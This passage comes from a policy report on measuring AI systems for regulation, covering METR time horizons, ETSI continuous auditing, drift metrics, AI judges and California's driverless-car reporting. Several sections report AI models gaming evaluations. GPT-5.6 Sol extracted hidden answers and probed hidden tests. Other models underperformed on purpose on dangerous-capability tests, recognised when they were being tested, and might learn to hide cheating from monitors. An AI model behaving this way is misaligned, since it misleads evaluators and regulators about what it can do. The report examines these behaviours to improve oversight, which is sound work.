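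Eriksson and colleagues mention a possible reply, that capability and safety are closely linked. More knowledge does make a chatbot less likely to give false medical advice, but it can also make the chatbot more useful to an attacker, so a high score doesn't show whether the model is safer overall. More recent results suggest that some safety measures may not track capability. In a comparison of only five models, AISI found no correlation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the rate depends largely on how a company trains its models. The same comparison is a useful check on any proposed safety indicator, because a regulator learns little from an indicator that ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge test.

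### One model and three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which some experts have proposed as an indicator for loss of control over AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that a model would complete half the time. The organisation pays professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

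chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to three hours, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what the model can do reliably.

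The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work unsupervised. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and argues that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges the lack of realism, and considers results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

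In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate answers designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. The last column of the table below compares each estimate with a hypothetical legal threshold of 24 hours.

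| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below, but uncertain |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but uncertain |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Above |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks legitimately without the shortcut. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

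A regulator could still use a time horizon to decide which models need closer examination. It would have to specify in advance how to score cheating, and the best method depends on the purpose. A customer who wants to know whether the model can do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities has more reason to look at the higher figures, since breaking into a test system also takes skill. The regulator could also require evaluators to report all three numbers and treat the result as inconclusive if they fall on different sides of the threshold.

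METR did much the same in practice. It set its own measurement aside and relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence came partly from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

### When a model recognises a test

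A model may also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, researchers could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This does not show that the difference in internal activity affects how the models behave.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which awareness of a test changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not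 One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify what kind of awareness the researchers measured.

A model that recognises a test can produce a result that is too good or too bad. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A regulator therefore can't correct for recognition with a fixed discount like the one in the example where a score of 3 meant a true value of 1.5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was probably the right decision, but it leaves a regulator without a score.

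### Volkswagen and the legal test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can happen when a legal test becomes the target. US law required manufacturers to show in a laboratory test that their cars met emission limits. The procedure was public and always followed the same pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

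The laboratory equipment correctly measured the car's exhaust during the test, but the result was misleading because the car behaved differently on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by driving diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on their routes. In 2017 the EU added road tests to its approval procedure. It initially allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because traffic and weather make road tests less repeatable.

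Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive the regulator, and US law already banned the kind of software they used. An AI model might learn to treat tests differently without anyone at the company wanting it to. A ban on deliberate deception would deter some companies, but it wouldn't cover that case.

There is hardly any direct evidence of companies gaming legal thresholds for AI. SWE-bench is a leaderboard, the answer-length example concerns training rewards, and the models that cheated in METR's and AISI's tests were taking capability evaluations with no legal pass mark. OpenAI's use of coding tests under its Preparedness Framework is closer to a legal threshold, but the framework is company policy. New York's hiring law does prescribe a metric, but nobody has established whether employers with bad results avoid publishing them.

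Few AI laws contain a numerical threshold, so the lack of cases is not very reassuring. A capability threshold would also give companies a reason to score low, unlike a leaderboard, because a low score could exempt them from duties. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues describe, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were able to follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. This shows that such deception is technically possible, but it isn't evidence that any company has tried it. Legal penalties may make companies less likely to game an official test than a leaderboard, but they didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests.

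### Hidden tests and several indicators

A regulator can limit memorised answers by keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly. It can also compare a model's results on questions written before and after the model's training cutoff, as in the GPT-4 example. However, secrecy makes faults in the test harder to find. Outside engineers could examine SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. A company whose model failed a secret test would have to trust that the test was fair. After the decision, the regulator could show the company the questions its model failed, and then retire them.

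Writing replacement tests takes expert time, and switching to them makes it harder to compare models over the years. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before it expanded its tasks in January 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated, with few tasks left that were too hard for the best models. Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop a model from cheating during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden answers.

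Using several indicators reduces the effect of luck. In the earlier example, suppose a regulator averages four tests with independent errors instead of relying on one. The variance of the noise falls from 1 to 1/4, so a system with an average score of 3 has an expected true value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1/4), or 2.4 instead of 1.5. The benefit disappears if all four tests share the same error, for instance because general capability raises the score on each of them. Four tests also cost more than one, and someone has to decide what happens when their results conflict.

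Each additional test also has to be checked. *AI benchmarking* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends relying on a benchmark only if it has good documentation, clearly defined tasks and regular updates, among other conditions. Checking the tasks takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430. A regulator would therefore probably need to concentrate on the few benchmarks that affect legal duties.

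### Outside testers and transcripts

Outside testers have less reason to want a particular result, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions and let it read the model's reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. A law could remove that veto while still protecting trade secrets. METR's usual process also takes at least one to two weeks, a significant delay for a company waiting to release a product.

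The testers also need to read what the model did. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and it built an automated monitor to search for cheating at larger scale. Asking the model isn't enough, because in AISI's experiments models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor can miss attempts.

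A full METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, so reading them all at 20 minutes each would take a reviewer more than 330 hours. METR therefore uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. This is practical, but reviewers will probably miss cheating that neither the software nor an initial manual check flags. AISI believes that no model has cheated successfully in its published results, but acknowledges that it can only be sure about the attempts it caught.

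The cheating rate could also become a target. If a developer trained its model to avoid setting off the monitor, the model might learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping. METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train its models on their written reasoning in this way. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A regulator should therefore ask how a developer reduced the cheating rate before treating the reduction as an improvement.

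### Checks against real outcomes

METR's study with software maintainers shows how to check a benchmark against its real purpose. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code from five models, the newest from 2025, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its attempts approved would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

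The study shows that a pass rate of 60% on the benchmark is a poor estimate of how much usable code a company would get. It doesn't show that the models can't write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally respond to comments and try again. The reviews also weren't fully realistic, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks.

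Expert review is slower and more subjective than an automated test, so a regulator couldn't require it for every version of a model. The regulator could instead have experts review a random sample of the passing results and report the share they accept next to the benchmark score. The experts would need to repeat the review for new models. METR found weak evidence that benchmark scores were rising faster than the maintainers' approval rate. If so, a correction based on last year's models would overstate the performance of this year's models.

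## Continuous auditing: the ETSI specification and monitoring after release

Each test in the cases so far covers one version of a system at one time, and drift can make its results outdated. The EU's AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting evidence after the sale. A technical specification from January 2026 describes how software could turn that evidence into a verdict that changes from week to week.

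### Article 72 and the Spanish guides

Article 72 requires a provider to set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of the data will come from deployers, the organisations that use the AI system. The article sets no metric, threshold or frequency. The provider chooses these in a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation.

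The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a template for this plan by 2 February 2026. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing the template with guidance. A provider drafting a plan should therefore check the amended article before relying on advice that mentions a template.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published more detailed advice in 16 guides, based on a sandbox in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. *New AESIA guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act* (Valín) describes them as practical, non-binding recommendations. AESIA offered them as a basis for the guides the Commission was then preparing, and promised to update its own once the Omnibus was approved.

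Guide 13 covers monitoring. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a monitoring system needs software that captures indicators from the running system, logs them and raises automatic alerts. It also needs screens where supervisors can analyse the results. The provider should regularly test speed and accuracy, and train the supervisors in how the system works.

A provider of software that ranks job applications might log how often recruiters overrule the ranking. This indicator is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If recruiters overrule the software less often, the rankings may have improved, or the recruiters may have stopped checking them. A periodic test on applications that experts have already assessed would help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to combine continuous indicators with occasional tests.

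Guide 14 explains what to do if monitoring uncovers a serious incident. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it. The deadline is two days for a widespread breach or an incident involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The first report may be incomplete. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could affect the investigation of the causes. Engineers will want to repair a dangerous fault at once, so the monitoring plan should require them to first switch off the function and save a copy of the faulty version.

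### The ETSI method step by step

ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008) in 2026. In a traditional audit, people interview staff and inspect documents over a limited period, then write a report. Under ETSI's method, software collects logs, test results and samples of output, compares them with preset thresholds and updates the AI system's conformity status.

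ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require continuous auditing, though it acknowledges that the AI Act itself doesn't. The specification isn't a harmonised standard, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The provider can still use the audit results as evidence in its technical documentation and quality management system.

One of ETSI's two worked examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The danger is that it copies a name, email address or phone number into a summary or a log.

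| Step | What the provider decides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which rules apply | Data protection by design (GDPR, Article 25) and robustness (AI Act, Article 15) |
| Quality dimensions | Which broad properties are at stake | Privacy and accountability |
| Risks | What could go wrong | Personal data appears in answers or logs |
| Measurable requirement | What the system must do, and how often to check | No readable personal data in answers or logs; check weekly and whenever a new version goes live |
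| Metric and threshold | Which number to compute, and its limit | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data; at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | Which tools and records to use | A model that recognises names and a search for patterns such as phone numbers; keep the evidence for 180 days |
| Conformity status | Whether the result is within the limit | 0.3%, so "conformant" |

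If rules conflict during scoping, legal obligations take priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy. The provider records its choices in a file that both people and software can read, and the file configures the automatic checks. This helps engineers because the rule they discuss with the lawyers is the one the software applies. It also helps auditors because ETSI requires every result to link back through the metric, requirement and risk to the original rule. An auditor who doubts the 0.5% figure can trace it to the law behind it and the team responsible for it.

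Many AI products contain parts from several suppliers, so a company can also use the file to request a supplier's latest assessment. If it builds the support assistant on someone else's language model, it could include the model's status in its own report. But a status of "conformant" only means that the model met the supplier's thresholds, and the supplier may have tested it on English tickets when the company's customers write in Spanish. The company would therefore also need the underlying tests.

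Another weakness of the method is that, at the risk stage, a provider may accept a risk instead of reducing it, and the assessment then no longer covers that risk. A provider could accept that the assistant sometimes gives wrong refund advice, never measure it, and still publish a clean report. In its framework, NIST at least tells organisations to record the risks they can't measure. An auditor could ask for a similar list of accepted risks, with the name of the person who accepted each one and the reason.

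### Triggers and the three assessment paths

An assessment can begin on a schedule, after an update, or in response to an event such as marked drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Scheduled checks are predictable and easy to audit, but faults can go undetected between them. If the assistant writes 3,000 answers a day and a fault begins just after the weekly scan, it can affect 21,000 answers before the next scan. An event trigger can shorten this delay only if some other indicator is running between scans.

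Every assessment produces a report with the supporting evidence. What happens next depends on which of three paths the provider has chosen:

- **Self-assessment:** the provider reviews the report and records the conformity status itself.
- **Third-party assessment:** an outside body receives the report and evidence, possibly through a continuous data link, and makes its own decision.
- **Certification:** an accredited body audits the evidence from either of the other paths and grants, renews or revokes a certificate.

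ETSI suggests that certification could lead to a "living certificate", which software would renew or revoke as new data arrives. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially.

On all three paths, the provider defines the scope and leads the choice of metrics and thresholds. An outside assessor verifies or accepts those choices "where applicable". On the self-assessment path, the provider also acts as the auditor and issues the statement of conformity. ETSI still requires the auditor to be independent and objective, but it is hard to see how a provider auditing its own system can be independent.

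The specification allows useful outside scrutiny by having stakeholders review and approve the measurement plan before the first assessment and again after significant changes. An outside auditor's time is probably best spent on this review, because software can compare 0.3% with 0.5% but can't judge whether 0.5% is acceptable. However, ETSI defines stakeholders so broadly that a provider could seek approval from its customers and leave out anyone who represents the people whose data might leak.

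### A support assistant that may leak personal data

The requirement in ETSI's example allows no readable personal data, but the threshold allows it in 0.5% of entries. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms, and that the engineering team considered a leak rate below 0.5% an acceptable risk. The first reason concerns scanner errors, while the second accepts real leaks.

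Suppose the scanner checked 20,000 entries and flagged 0.3% of them, or 60. Depending on how many of those were false alarms, the assistant may have leaked personal data anywhere from 0 to 60 times. Someone could read the 60 entries in an hour or two and count the real leaks. The company could then set a threshold of zero confirmed leaks and use the 0.5% figure only to decide when the scanner needs attention.

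The scanner may also miss leaks. If *p* is the true share of entries with personal data, the share the scanner flags is:

flagged share = *p* × (share of leaks it catches) + (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate)

If the scanner raises no false alarms but catches only half the leaks, a flagged share of 0.3% means a true leak rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. The more leaks a scanner misses, the lower the measured rate. To estimate the share it misses, engineers could plant invented names and phone numbers in a copy of the logs and count how many the scanner finds.

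The requirement calls for weekly checks, but the sample report gives one figure for all of July. If the leak rate were 0.1% in three weeks and 0.9% in the fourth, with the same number of entries each week, the average would be 0.3%. The company would pass a monthly check even though it would have failed a weekly check in the fourth week.

The specification requires providers to identify the uncertainty in their measurements, including errors by any AI in the testing tool. The scanner in the example uses a model to recognise names, yet the report gives the 0.3% figure without stating its uncertainty. If this figure came from three hits in 1,000 entries, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.88%, so the true flagged share could easily be above the limit. With 30 hits in 10,000 entries, the interval would run from about 0.2% to 0.43%.

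A data protection authority could reasonably object to the word "conformant". The report lists Article 25 of the GDPR among its references, but the GDPR contains no allowance for leaks in 0.5% of entries. "Within the company's limit" would be more accurate. The format does make the discrepancy easy for an outsider to spot, because it puts the requirement, threshold and result close together.

### Measuring drift

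ETSI's other example is software that forecasts demand for an online retailer. If customers start buying different products, the training data no longer resembles current orders and the forecasts may become less accurate. The software compares the two with the population stability index (PSI), which many companies use to measure drift. It divides the data into categories and computes:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

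The expected shares come from the training data and the actual shares from recent use. Suppose a shop's orders have changed as follows:

| Product | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| Toys | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Electronics | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the data is stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and anything higher means major drift. The shop's 0.063 counts as stable, although the share of electronics has grown by half. If the forecasts are typically off by 5% for clothing and toys and by 20% for electronics, the average error has risen from 8% to 9.5%. Whether that matters depends on what unsold electronics cost the shop, which the index doesn't measure.

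The index can also miss a complete failure, such as a bank assistant that still quotes an old transfer fee. If customers asked the same mix of questions as before, the PSI of those questions would be zero even though every answer about the fee was wrong. Input drift is a reason to retest the system, but a lack of drift doesn't show that the system still works.

In the ETSI example, the team sets the limit at 0.20 and the index reaches 0.27. After three consecutive days above the limit, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)". The team then has just over a week to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it processes the inputs. Retraining makes sense if customers' habits have changed. But a broken data feed that labels half the clothing as toys would also raise the index, and retraining would fit the model to the wrong labels. The plan should require someone to find out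 why the index rose before choosing a remedy.

The usual limits also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, chance gives an average PSI of roughly (number of categories − 1) / (number of recent records), provided the training set is much larger than the recent sample. With ten categories and 100 records a day, the average is 0.09, and the index would exceed 0.1 on about a third of days without real drift. With 10,000 records a day, the average is only 0.0009, so even a PSI of 0.02 would be clear evidence of a change. An engineer should set the limit from past variation in the system's own data. If a regulator prescribed 0.1 for everyone, small deployers would get many false alarms and large ones would overlook real changes.

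### Fifty checks and a daily alarm

Even well-calibrated checks raise many false alarms when there are enough of them. Suppose a provider runs 50 independent checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

Staff would have to handle at least one false alarm on about 40% of days. The expected average is 0.5 a day, or about 180 a year, which at an hour each would take more than a month of one person's working time. In practice, indicators often change together. A holiday sale might affect ten at once, which would mean fewer days with alarms but more alarms on each of them.

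Under ETSI's method, the provider revokes or adjusts the conformity status when a result falls outside its threshold. If the provider applied this rule to each of the 50 checks, a good system would lose its status on two days out of five. Customers would soon ignore the status, and staff might ignore the alarms.

The provider could make each check stricter. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02% per check, only about 1% of days would have a false alarm, but the checks would also miss more real problems. If an indicator's noise is normally distributed, a rise of three standard deviations would trigger the original check on the first day 75% of the time and the stricter one 29% of the time.

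Waiting for three consecutive days above the limit, as in ETSI's forecasting example, removes most one-day flukes. It also delays the response by at least two days, and often longer, because after a rise of three standard deviations the measured value would exceed the original limit on all of the first three days only about 42% of the time. That delay may be acceptable for a stock forecast, but it would be too long for leaked medical records.

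It would be better to have a named person investigate each alarm within a fixed time, and to change the conformity status only if the investigation confirms a breach. For the most serious risks, the provider could switch off the function during the investigation. A regulator could check the alarm log to see how many alarms staff investigated, how long the investigations took and how many alarms were real. If hardly any were real, the limits are probably too tight or the checks poorly chosen.

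### What monitors still lack

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues problems that experts raised about monitoring AI systems after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It doesn't establish how common each problem is or which monitoring methods work best.

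The most basic gap is the lack of ground truth, the correct answers to compare a system's output against. In everyday use, these are often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank that uses AI to approve loans may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Until then, it can measure drift in the applications, but it can't directly measure whether its decisions have become worse.

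Experts can label a sample of recent cases, but detecting small changes requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, a provider needs about 1,100 labelled cases from before the change and 1,100 from after it. At five minutes a case, labelling each batch takes more than 90 hours. Asking users takes less expert time, but one workshop participant warned that most people ignore surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy.

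Practitioners also lack agreed methods for detecting drift. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as a barrier, and participants asked how to set a baseline and what deviation from it should prompt action. The lack of agreed methods supports ETSI's decision to make providers write down and justify their thresholds, but it also means two providers can follow the specification and reach different verdicts on similar systems.

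Incident counts have a similar problem because "AI incident" has no settled definition, and each public database applies its own criteria. A company that counts only cases in which somebody was hurt would report fewer incidents than one that counts every wrong refund, even if its product were worse. Participants added that existing efforts depend heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases over small errors that affect thousands of people. Regulators of driverless cars have one advantage, which is that a crash is a much clearer event to count.

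The information needed for monitoring is also split between providers and deployers. A provider often doesn't know how its model is used unless deployers monitor that use and report back, while deployers can't see how the model works or what data went into it. Monitoring under Article 72 depends on data from deployers, but Rao and colleagues describe several reasons for them to withhold it. Logs may contain personal data that the deployer can't legally share without consent, contracts with business customers may forbid sharing, and a company has little to gain from publicising its own incidents.

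Aggregate figures could solve part of this problem. A hospital might send a provider weekly error counts by type of patient without sending the patients' records. The provider could specify the format and define what counts as an error in the sales contract. But small groups would still need protection, because "one error, one patient aged over 90" could reveal who the patient was.

### AI judges as compliance monitors

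When human labels are scarce, AI models can judge the output instead. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes "governance from metrics", the principle that a provider should continuously assess a system's compliance using data from its operation. The preprint describes GovLLM, an open-source program in which AI judges score a chatbot's answers on criteria such as privacy, transparency and resistance to manipulation.

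Each judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 on every criterion, and the program combines the scores using weights the operator chooses. A model that falls below the minimum on any criterion receives no more requests of that type until someone re-evaluates it. The judges are small models that run on the operator's computers, so customers' messages don't have to go to an outside company.

The most original part of the proposal is how it handles disagreement between judges. Other systems usually average the judges' scores or take a vote. Dussert treats a wide spread as a sign that the rule may be unclear in that case and sends the case to a human. Suppose four judges give an answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is a fairly high 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.21. If the operator has set the limit for the standard deviation at 0.15, a person decides the case.

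To test the judges, Dussert prepared 49 prompt-response pairs, with expected answers to four yes-or-no questions about each. Four small models answered the questions in three different orders. The table shows how often they gave the expected answer.

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Rearranged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
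| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Mistral 7B did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 50%. None of the averages reached the 70% that Dussert had set as the minimum for a reliable judge. Rearranging the questions lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%, although the responses it was judging hadn't changed.

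A judge's explanations don't guarantee that its verdicts are correct either. Mistral 7B's verdicts were often wrong, but in a separate test its reasons clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time, so a compliance officer would find them coherent.

Assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it raised agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert chose the judges and measured the improvement on the same 49 cases, so the figure probably overstates how well the panel would do on new ones. With at most ten cases per criterion, some of the choices may also reflect luck. On human oversight, for example, Qwen3 beat Phi-4-mini by 66.7% to 65.8%. Experts still need to validate the expected answers, and larger models might do considerably better.

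This panel also conflicts with using disagreement between judges as a warning signal. In everyday use, GovLLM gives each criterion to one specialised judge, so there is no second score to compare. All the judges score the same answer only in a separate comparison mode. An operator who wanted the warning signal in everyday use would have to run several judges on every answer, or at least on a sample.

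Even then, disagreement is useful only if the judges are fairly good. Suppose four judges each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently. They will all agree only about 16% of the time (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), so 84% of cases would go to a human. When they agree, they will all be wrong about one time in six. If each judge is right 90% of the time, about a third of cases would go to a human, and unanimous errors would be very rare. In practice, models often learn from similar data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and unanimous mistakes will be more common than this calculation suggests.

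In an extreme case from the preprint, Phi-4-mini scored one of its own answers 0 and Qwen3 scored the same answer 1. The rule may have been ambiguous, or one of the judges may have been wrong. Dussert suggests adding cases like this to the set with known answers, and leaves it to future research to test whether disagreement identifies unclear cases.

The proposal's title raises the objection that someone has to validate the AI judges. In Singapore's assurance pilot, most teams that used AI judges had experts check a sample of the verdicts. ETSI requires providers to account for errors made by AI in their testing tools, so a provider that used GovLLM under the specification would have to report results like those in the table alongside the compliance scores.

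The operator could test the disagreement signal by having experts review a random sample of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The sample must include answers on which the judges agreed, since those would otherwise never reach a human. If the experts found violations in 20% of the disputed answers and 2% of the others, the signal would be a good way to choose which answers they review. If they found 20% and 18%, the operator would do better to choose answers at random.

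## Driverless cars: from disengagements to crash rates

Companies do much of their driverless car testing in California. For about ten years, the best-known safety indicator there was how often a car stopped driving itself, even though crashes are clear events to count. The state dropped that indicator in April 2026 and now asks for data on crashes, breakdowns and miles driven.

### Counting disengagements

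A 2012 law required California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to adopt the rules necessary for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2017). From 2014 the DMV let companies test cars with a safety driver and required them to report "disengagements" each year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies had to state the type of road, the cause, who had initiated the disengagement and how many miles each car had driven.

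A test car rarely crashes while an alert driver can take over, so its crash record is a poor guide to how it would drive alone. Disengagements appealed as an indicator because they are much more frequent than crashes and should become rarer as the system improves. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles one year and 124 in 635,868 miles the next, a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Campaigners also used the figures. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog cited the first reports as evidence that the cars still needed a licensed driver, according to Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control*.

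### Why a lower rate could mislead

Each company decided for itself whether safety had "required" a takeover. Suppose the drivers at two companies each take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. One company reports all 100. The other replays them in a simulator, concludes that the car would have been safe without a takeover in 90 cases, and reports only ten, so its rate looks ten times better for the same driving. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that it set its thresholds conservatively and had a process for identifying the disengagements that might matter for safety. This approach is sensible engineering, but it makes the count depend on the company's judgement.

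The rate also depended on where the cars drove. For example, a system might need help once every 20,000 miles on motorways and once every 1,000 miles in a city centre. It would report about 0.15 disengagements per 1,000 miles if 90% of its miles were on motorways, and about 0.9 if 90% were in the city centre.

A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Goodhart's law was more dangerous than usual here because the indicator counted a safety precaution. An outsider couldn't tell from a report whether the system had improved or the drivers were waiting longer.

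The reports also left out the cars that mattered most to the public. Companies with a deployment permit, which lets them carry paying customers, didn't have to file disengagement reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The last yearly reports covered just over 9 million test miles (California DMV, 2026). Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and September 2025, presumably many of them under its deployment permit.

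Regulators stressed that the disengagement reports were for transparency, not for ranking companies, according to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*. But people will rank companies by any figure that all of them publish every year. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had also complained that companies had to report routine takeovers with no bearing on safety.

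### What California counts now

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the yearly report with a set of more specific reports, most of them monthly. The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, and the new reporting duties began 120 days later, on 26 August.

| Report | What counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Dangerous decisions by a system that hasn't malfunctioned |
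| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it | Long stops that end when the car drives on by itself |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Failures to brake, and anything on slower streets |
| Miles | Autonomous miles driven by each car | How difficult the roads were |

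Companies must now report system failures even if a simulation suggests that nothing would have happened. This closes one of the gaps in the old definition, but companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. The reporting duties, except the one on hard braking, also apply to deployed cars.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows why the definition of an immobilisation matters. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited 53 minutes on hold. According to the Assembly's briefing, the cars eventually completed their trips. If they did this without a human driver, many of the stops may not count as immobilisations, although they blocked the streets. A count of stops lasting two minutes or more would be harder to dispute.

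The braking report is well justified, because 58% of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. For each event, the company must state what the car's software identified as the reason for braking, including "no recognized object". Engineers can use that to find phantom braking. Limiting the total number of events would be a mistake, though, because a car that braked too late for pedestrians could still stay under the limit.

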